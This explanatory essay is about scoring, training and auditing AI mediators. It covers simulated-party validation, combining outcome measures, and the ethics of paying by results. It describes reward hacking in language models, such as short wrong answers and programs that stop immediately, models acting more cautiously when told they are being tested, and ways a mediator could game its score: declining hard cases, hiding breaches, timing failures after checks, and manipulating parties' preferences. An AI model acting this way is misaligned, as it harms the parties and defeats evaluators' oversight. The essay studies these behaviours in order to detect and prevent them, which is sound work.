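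The drop in agreement between rounds may exaggerate how quickly models and people diverge. The exercise with the most agreement, on a wildfire, had no second round. Under the published instructions, the models also had to choose for both rounds at once, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The study also doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. Still, simulating a five-year follow-up depends on the models' later choices, which the study gives no reason to trust.

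The students were not experts, but a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the study found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious fault in a simulator that has to play both cautious and reckless governments.

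Payne had three newer models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another, which is useful in a simulator because parties that never cheat can't test an agreement. But no model ever accommodated its rival or withdrew, even under acute pressure. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. Deadlines also affected the models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. The end of a fixed-term agreement is a deadline too, so the choice of model could determine whether a simulated treaty survives its last year.

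Simulated parties may therefore be too agreeable in a civil dispute and too stubborn in a nuclear crisis. A developer can't correct for both by lowering every forecast by the same amount.

### How a mediator learns the simulator's habits

Short-cut Resolution showed that a judge model can pass an unfinished agreement. A mediator can exploit simulated parties too. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so one that plays a company may treat the agreement as instructions and comply more readily than a real company would. If firm wording such as "the company must always" makes the model even more compliant, a mediator that writes this way will earn higher rewards. The survival rate of its agreements might rise from 60% to 85% in simulation while staying at 60% in reality.

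This can happen even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose a mediator can choose among 100 drafts, each with a real 60% chance of lasting five years, and the simulator's forecasts vary randomly around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest forecast will be about 85% on average, but the draft that received it still has only a 60% chance of lasting. Training repeats this selection many times, and it also teaches the mediator to write more of the kinds of drafts the simulator overrates.

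One defense is to have another model reword each agreement, without changing the obligations, before the simulated parties read it. If the forecast then drops by 20 points, the original wording had probably raised it. A person should check a sample of the reworded agreements, because a small change in wording can change what a party owes.

Another option is to learn from real people, as Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, a study of AI facilitators for group conversations. They cite evidence that groups of language models behave differently from human groups and miss the dynamics of conflict, so they recorded 432 three-person conversations in which people discussed a policy, divided money, or chose a charity. A language model used these conversations to write itself a list of rules for when to speak and what to say. A judge model, whose ratings agreed well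 with human ones (a kappa of 0.70), compared each new version of the rules with the last.

The judge preferred the model's choices to those of facilitators with expert-written instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half, on recorded conversations the model hadn't learned from. The researchers then tried the new facilitator with 154 new groups. People reported less friction, and the facilitator spoke 25% less often. But its win with the judge did not lead to more agreements in these live groups. Only 76.8% of them reached a valid division of the money, compared with 84.6% under the expert-written instructions, although that difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not randomly assign groups to the two facilitators.

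Liu, Kuo and colleagues point out that the judge scored each decision separately, so it rewarded staying silent at any given moment without considering the effect of staying silent throughout. A simulated follow-up avoids that problem by running the whole agreement to its end. It still has to rely on simulated people, because nobody has recordings of what real parties would do over five years under an agreement a mediator has just drafted.

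### Checking a simulator

The most direct way to check simulated parties is to replay old agreements and compare the simulated results with what happened. The outcomes must not be in the model's training data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, which used language models to simulate the two world wars. A model trained on accounts of those wars could get the outcome right from memorization alone. Pozniak and Sania warn more generally that test questions can leak into training data.

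Agreements that ended after the model's training cutoff avoid this problem, but there will be few of them for a new model. Confidential records are a better source. A court could supply several hundred settlements with payment records that were never published. The developer can also ask the model how each case ended and drop any case whose outcome seems to have been in its training data. The simulator then has to be more accurate than a simple guess. If defendants paid 70% of the settlements, always predicting "paid" would be right 70% of the time.

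Treaties are harder to use because the model's training data probably includes accounts of them. Changing the countries' names may not be enough to disguise a famous treaty.

The developer should also change the models that play the parties. When AgentMediation replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GLM-4-Plus, competing parties still did worst and compromising and collaborating ones still did well, but the success rates changed a lot. The rate for accommodating parties, for example, fell from 97% to 75%. Letting parties change their style during the talks made an even larger difference. In a sample of 100 cases, DeepSeek-V3's success rate with parties who avoided conflict was 36% when they had to keep that style and 85% when they could change it. If a finding that one mediator beats another holds under such changes, a developer can have some confidence in it, but much less in any particular survival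 rate.

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The number of models for which the chance of success mattered most was 17 before the sentence was added, but afterward civilian casualties mattered most for 12. If a model playing a government recognizes a safety test, it might therefore keep a treaty it would otherwise break. The developer should run the follow-up with and without such cues, and perhaps in several languages, since *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites evidence that the language of a prompt affects a model's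 value judgments.

The developer can check whether a mediator has learned its simulators' habits by training it with two simulators and testing it with a third. If forecast survival rises by 20 points with the first two but only 3 with the third, most of the improvement probably isn't real. A similar rise with all three is stronger evidence of improvement but doesn't prove it, because the simulators may share the same habits. The third simulator also stops being an independent test once the developer starts using its scores to choose between mediators.

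Only real follow-up can show whether the forecasts are right, and checking only their average is not enough. Suppose a simulator gives half of a mediator's agreements a 90% chance of lasting and the other half 50%, but 72% of the first group and 68% of the second actually last. The average forecast of 70% is right, but the forecasts barely distinguish agreements that last from those that don't. If the mediator learned to turn every agreement of the second kind into one of the first, its forecast survival rate would rise by 20 percentage points, while the real rate would rise by about 2.

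For small debts, a court can make this comparison within a year or two. It should repeat the comparison after each round of training, because the new mediator may write kinds of agreements that the simulator has never scored. There may never be enough treaties to make the comparison, but simulated parties can still help if the mediator uses them to look for weaknesses before anyone signs. If the simulated company A keeps releasing untested models in year three, the mediator can ask the real companies what would stop that from happening. The companies can judge whether the danger is real, so this use doesn't depend on the simulator's survival rate being accurate.

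## Combining the measures and testing the score for gaming

Mediators can rank differently on signatures, compliance, duration, and each party's gain. A court choosing one mediator, or a developer that needs one number for training, must decide how to combine these measures. A mediator can learn to exploit the combined score too.

### Three mediators compared

Suppose a court gives three AI mediators 100 similar cases each. If the parties reach no deal, each gets 0. If both sides keep an agreement, each gets 10. If one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets −15. Mediator A gets 90 agreements signed, of which 45 hold. Mediator B gets 60, of which 48 hold. Mediator C gets 95 shallow agreements that everyone keeps, each worth 0.5 to each party.

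| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Share of signed agreements kept | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Average result of the worse-off party | −2.25 | +3.0 | +0.475 |
| Average sum over both parties | +4.5 | +8.4 | +0.95 |

To get the third row, the evaluator takes the worse-off party's result in each case and averages it over all 100 cases, including those without a deal. For mediator A, this gives

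(45 × 10 + 45 × (−15) + 10 × 0) / 100 = −2.25

The mediators rank C, A, B by signature rate; C, B, A by the share of agreements kept; and B, C, A by the result of the worse-off party. C leads on the first two measures because its agreements require so little of the parties. Summing both parties' results puts A second, which makes it look useful even though 45 of its 100 cases left a party 15 points worse off than no deal would have.

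A party could reasonably sign one of A's agreements if it is equally likely to be the victim or the one who breaks the agreement, because signing is then worth 2.5 points on average. But if tenants are always the victims, a tenant who signs loses 2.5 points on average. B does better than A in both cases. Measuring the worse-off party's result is a cautious choice that makes sense when the evaluator doesn't know who bears the risk.

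The order also depends on v, the number of points the victim of a broken agreement loses. The worse-off party's average result is 4.5 − 0.45v with A and 4.8 − 0.12v with B. C's result doesn't depend on v, because nobody breaks its agreements.

| Victim's loss | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.25 | +4.2 | +0.475 | B, A, C |
| 15 | −2.25 | +3.0 | +0.475 | B, C, A |
| 40 | −13.5 | 0 | +0.475 | C, B, A |

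A falls behind C when the victim's loss passes about 8.9 points, and B falls behind C at about 36. A loss that large compared with a gain of 10 is hard to imagine for most debts, but easier to imagine for a state that has destroyed its missiles while its rival secretly kept some. That state might be right to prefer C's modest agreements.

B's lead over C depends more on the assumptions than on chance. With 100 independent cases, B's true average is probably between 1.4 and 4.6, well above C's. But if C's agreements were worth 3.2 points to each party instead of 0.5, C would overtake B, so the court should check its estimate of their value carefully.

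### Ways to combine measures

The most common method is a weighted sum. If the court gives equal weight to the signature rate and the share of agreements kept, A scores (90 + 50) / 2 = 70, and B scores (60 + 80) / 2 = 70. They tie, even though one tends to hurt the worse-off party and the other tends to help. C scores 97.5 and would win under any weights, because it leads on both measures.

A weighted sum can also mislead a developer during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format, and a suitable length. In one run, the model learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Within five training steps, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its reward for correct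 answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

After this training with equal weights, one model's average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, even though the average of its accuracy, format, and length scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. A second model, which started out much weaker at math, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same equal weights. Yuan and colleagues got better accuracy from both models by adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that lagged, fluctuated, or stopped improving. A court comparing mediators can't adjust the weights this way, because scores are comparable only if the weights stay fixed.

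*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI systems tend to learn to pursue the easier of two rewards. Suppose a mediator earns one point for finishing within an hour and one for an agreement that lasts, but can't do both. If rushing always succeeds and careful work succeeds 90% of the time, rushing earns an average of 1.0 points and careful work 0.9. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of training, any rule that treats two such rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone will lead the system to pursue the more reliable one, even if it starts out favoring the harder one. In one of the paper's calculations, the true result improved at first and got worse only later, so an early check would have missed the decline.

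The same problem appeared in their experiments with language models. Models given an extra reward for brevity guessed at math answers, and models given one for fast programs wrote programs that stopped immediately without solving anything. Giving the easy reward less weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that worked for one size of model failed for another.

Taking the minimum avoids this, because meeting only the easier goal earns nothing. The worse-off party's result is also a minimum, taken over parties instead of goals. The evaluator has to take this minimum in each case before averaging across cases. If plaintiffs and defendants are victims equally often, each group's average result with mediator A is +2.25, so an evaluator who averaged first would find that neither group lost.

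A minimum is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. Suppose two parties both gain 10, and the evaluator's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower estimate will be 5 in three quarters of cases and 15 in the rest, for an average of 7.5. With five parties, the average drops to about 5.3. A mediator that handles disputes among many parties would therefore get a lower score for equally good work, unless the evaluator compares mediators only on cases with the same number of parties.

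Another approach is to require a case to meet one condition before anything else counts. When Li and colleagues gave credit for brevity only if the answer was correct, one model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they added the two rewards. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a similar condition stopped a model from raising its reward by performing worse. It warns that a model learns nothing from a condition it almost never meets. If one practice mediation in 200 met the condition, the developer would first need to train on examples of good mediation, give partial credit, or start with easier disputes.

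For mediation, a natural condition is that nobody ends up worse off than with no deal. The developer must also decide how to score cases that fail this condition. If failed cases score 0 and the others score the sum of both parties' gains, A gets 9.0 and B gets 9.6. The scores are nearly equal because A's 45 harmful agreements subtract nothing from its score. A failed case should instead score the full loss of the party that was hurt.

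The developer can then add a small bonus for things like speed and satisfaction, but only in cases that pass, including those that end without a deal. If the bonus is at most 1 point per case, A can't score above −1.7, because only 55 of its cases pass. C can reach 1.475, which is still below the 3.0 that B scores without a bonus.

A court could also limit a mediator's overall rate of harmful agreements, but a strict limit can backfire. A 10% limit would exclude A (50%) and B (20%), leaving only C, which helps hardly anyone. A 25% limit would admit B, but with only 60 agreements, B's true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

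People who only want to compare mediators don't need a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Pareto selection as a method, which means dropping any option that another beats on every measure and then choosing among the rest. C beats A on signatures, the share kept, and the worse-off party's result, so the court can drop A and choose between B and C. Someone still has to make that choice, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that the parties, the host institution, and the paying client may want different things from an AI agent, so any order of priority will go against at least one of them.

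If people disagree about an assumption, the evaluator can score the mediators under several versions of it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does something similar in training, using a set of plausible proxies instead of one. If the court considered losses of 5, 15, and 40 for the victim and gave each mediator its worst score, C would beat B by 0.475 to 0, entirely because of the most extreme assumption. The court should therefore include only values that someone can defend with evidence.

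### Gaming that no single measure catches

A carefully combined score is still a proxy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy can be exploited unless the proxy or the true goal is constant. A proxy that always ranks behaviors exactly as the true goal does is also safe, but nobody has one for mediation. Developers should therefore look for exploits instead of hoping that the right formula has none. Because the proof covers every possible behavior, it doesn't show that a particular mediator will find an exploit.

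A mediator can raise its average by turning difficult cases away. If B had declined 30 of the 40 cases that ended without a deal, its average would have risen from 3.0 to 300 / 70 ≈ 4.3 without helping anyone. An AI mediator could have this opportunity, since one design that Garcia Ayala and colleagues explore has an agent meet the parties in advance to help decide whether a case is suitable. If the cases a mediator accepts look increasingly different from those it receives, it may be turning difficult ones away. Scoring every case the court refers, with 0 for those the mediator declines, removes the incentive.

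Some refusals are justified. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) from the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) require mediators to screen for domestic abuse and to help the parties look at other options if they can't take part safely. A court official could review such refusals and remove the justified ones from the score.

Because the mediator usually drafts the agreement, it can also influence who checks compliance. It might propose that each party certify its own performance, or that the parties bring complaints to the mediator before telling anyone else. If 30 of A's 45 broken agreements went unreported and the evaluator counted them as kept, A's score would rise from −2.25 to +5.25, well above B's. Phoning a random sample of parties would reveal unreported breaches. The evaluator should appoint the monitor and make sure the parties can report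 a breach without going through the mediator.

An agreement can also last because the parties can't manage without the mediator. Suppose two companies ask it to interpret an unclear clause every week. Their agreement may hold for years, then collapse when the developer retires the model. Continued help isn't bad in itself, and Beardsley recommends that mediators keep overseeing peace agreements. But the parties should gradually need less help, so it is a warning sign if their requests don't decline. A planned two-week break from the mediator, with a human on call, would show whether the parties can solve small problems themselves. The agreement should also name another person or process for settling disputes. The evaluator can give extra credit for how long an agreement lasts after the mediator stops being involved.

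If the mediator knows when the evaluator will check, it can focus on making the agreement last until then. It might schedule the largest payment just after the check or persuade an unhappy party to wait another month before leaving. A cluster of failures soon after the check is a sign of this. If about 2% of agreements fail each month for two years and 12% fail in month 25, the evaluator should suspect that the two-year check is the reason. One safeguard is to draw the date of the check at random, by a rule that everyone accepts before signing, and keep it secret. The evaluator should also keep following a sample of agreements after the check.

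The hardest kind of gaming to recognize is persuading the parties to want less. Suppose a claimant gives an apology 60 of her 100 points and money 40. An agreement that gives her all the money but no apology is worth 40 points to her. If the mediator convinces her that apologies are meaningless, and she moves 50 of those points to money, the same agreement is worth 90. *ProMediConv*'s measure of stance has a similar weakness, because it counts the difference between a party's first and last positions as progress. If a neighbor who rightly denies causing damage gives in and accepts the blame, the mediator gets a perfect score.

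People can change their minds for good reasons, for example when they learn that a court can't order an apology. Manipulation is more likely if parties' wishes keep shifting toward what the draft already contains, or if their original wishes return a few weeks after signing. The evaluator should record each party's weights before they meet the mediator, ask for them again a month after signing, and report the result under both sets of weights.

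Mediation rules also offer some protection. Under AFCC's standards, mediators should offer the parties time to think before they sign and advise them to have an independent attorney review the agreement. The New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, discusses an American Bar Association opinion on misleading statements by lawyers who mediate. Parties can reasonably expect an honest assessment from a neutral person, so a lawyer acting as mediator can't exaggerate in the ways the rules allow a party's own lawyer to. An evaluator could hold an AI mediator to the same standard by checking a sample of its statements about what would happen in court.

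### Testing the score before using it

A developer can test the score by building mediators that cheat on purpose. For example, it could instruct one version to hide breaches and another to turn away difficult cases, then run them all with simulated parties. The developer can see everything that happens in a simulation, so it can compare each version's score with how the parties actually fared. If the version that hides breaches outscores an honest one, the developer has found a flaw in the score before training a mediator to exploit it.

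This tests only the tricks that someone has thought of. To find others, the developer can train a mediator on the score and have people read its highest-scoring cases. The developer should also track each measure separately during training, since the total can rise while the most important part falls, as happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### Why mediators don't work for contingent fees

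Human mediators already have rules against one kind of payment by results. Under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association, and the Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator should not agree to a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the size of the settlement. "Should" allows exceptions only for very strong reasons. AFCC's standards for family mediators and the *California Rules of Court 2026* allow none.

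The main reason is impartiality. In *Contingency Fee*, the mediator Steve Mehta says he heard about a colleague who asked for 5% of the settlement in a case worth at least a million dollars, payable only if the parties settled. Every additional $100,000 from the defendant would earn the mediator another $5,000, which would give the mediator a reason to side with the plaintiff. Mehta adds that the parties could no longer trust the mediator's advice, because they would have to wonder whether it was meant to help them or to earn the fee.

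A fixed bonus for any settlement would give the mediator a reason to push both sides to sign, even though it wouldn't favor the plaintiff. The 2005 standards forbid mediators to undermine the parties' free choice for the sake of higher settlement rates or fees. Under the original 1994 version, mediators were not to let a desire for a high settlement rate guide their behavior.

Some people think the ban on contingent fees goes too far. Peppet (2003) argues for contingent-fee mediation in *Contractarian Economics and Mediation Ethics*, and Mehta summarizes his view as saying that a stake in the outcome doesn't automatically destroy neutrality. The Hawaii State Judiciary notes that a ban prevents sophisticated parties from using a type of fee they want. The loosest of the three possible rules it lists would allow such fees in special situations if both sides agree after getting competent advice.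 This argument is reasonable for two large companies with good lawyers, but much weaker for a tenant facing eviction who has to use whichever mediator the court provides.

Rewarding an AI mediator for signatures is much like paying a human mediator only when the parties settle. The AI has no use for money, but training pushes it toward settlement in the same way. A score based on the worse-off party's result is better because it gives the mediator no reason to favor one side or to prefer a harmful agreement to none.

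That score still depends on the result. The developer's fee would too if a court withheld a fifth of it until it knew how many agreements had lasted, as suggested earlier. Taken literally, the 2005 standards would discourage a human mediator from accepting such terms, so a court should check whether its own rules cover developers. It might be safer to pay a flat fee for each case and base the contract's renewal on an audit of several hundred cases. The court should also tell the parties what the developer trained the mediator to achieve before they agree to mediation.

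### Should mediators be judged on conduct instead?

Many mediators would object to being scored on outcomes. Garcia Ayala and colleagues found that many focus on communication and process because they have no authority to enforce an agreement. A mediator can listen carefully, explain everything honestly, and help write a sensible payment plan that still fails because the debtor loses his job the next month. The 2005 standards mostly concern conduct, such as honesty and procedural fairness, and discourage mediators from promising outcomes in their advertising.

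Another objection is that a mediator trained to produce certain outcomes might seem to violate neutrality every time it speaks. Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, argues that justice requires mediators to be neutral about the outcomes parties choose.

The point about luck is right for a single case but weaker across many. Suppose a good mediator's agreements hold 80% of the time and a poor one's hold 50%, and an evaluator thinks a new mediator is equally likely to be either. If its first agreement breaks, the chance that it is good falls only from 50% to 29%. If 10 of its first 20 agreements break, the chance falls to about 1%, provided the failures don't share a cause and the cases are of ordinary difficulty.

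Judging conduct alone would also create new ways to game the score. If a mediator earns a point for asking whether the defendant can pay, it can ask every defendant and ignore the answers. Evaluators also need outcomes to learn which conduct to reward. Pruitt and colleagues could link joint problem-solving to long-term success only because they went back to the parties months later.

Stulberg's objection applies most strongly to scores that favor particular terms, such as equal custody or a large payment. The score proposed here is based on what each party wanted, so a father who would happily give up money for more time with his children can do so without lowering the score. It isn't completely neutral, because it penalizes agreements that leave someone worse off by that person's own standards. But the profession isn't either. Under AFCC's standards, one reason to end a mediation is that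 the mediator reasonably believes the agreement is unconscionable or unsafe.

The best reply to the conduct objection is to judge mediators on both conduct and outcomes. A mediator that lies to a party should get no credit for the case, even if the agreement lasts ten years. Outcomes can then show which of the honest mediators are most useful. For a single treaty, where luck could explain almost any result, conduct should count for most of the judgment.

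### Training, choosing a mediator, or auditing

A score good enough for an audit may not be good enough for training. In an audit, people measure what a mediator has already done, and they can investigate anything that looks strange and ignore the score when it is clearly wrong. Training adjusts the mediator thousands of times to raise the score, usually without anyone reading most of the conversations, so a small flaw in the score can shape the mediator's whole behavior.

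Choosing between finished mediators falls in between, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose several mediators are equally good and each one's average score, like B's, typically differs from its true value by about 0.8 points. The top scorer among three will look about 0.7 points better than it is, and the top scorer among 100 about 2.0 points better. B's lead over C was about 2.5 points, which is convincing in a comparison of three but much less so if B was the best of 100 versions. The court can correct for this by testing the winner on new cases.

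A developer should train on the score only where it can check the results against real outcomes within a reasonable time, as in small claims. It should also keep one measure out of the training, such as confidential interviews with a sample of the parties. If the score keeps rising while the interview results get worse, the developer should stop and go back to an earlier version of the mediator. The interviews remain useful only as long as the developer doesn't train on them.

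Audits need the parties' cooperation, partly because of confidentiality rules. Unless the parties agree to more or the law requires it, the 2005 standards let a mediator report little beyond whether the parties appeared and reached a resolution, which is only enough to calculate a signature rate. But under the 1994 version, confidentiality shouldn't prevent responsible people from monitoring and evaluating mediation programs, and researchers could study individual cases with the parties' permission.

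The court should ask for this permission before the mediation starts, when neither side knows whether it will have something to hide. Some parties will refuse, and they may be the ones most likely to break an agreement, so the audit should report how many refused for each mediator. There are so few treaties that the score can probably be used only for careful audits of this kind.
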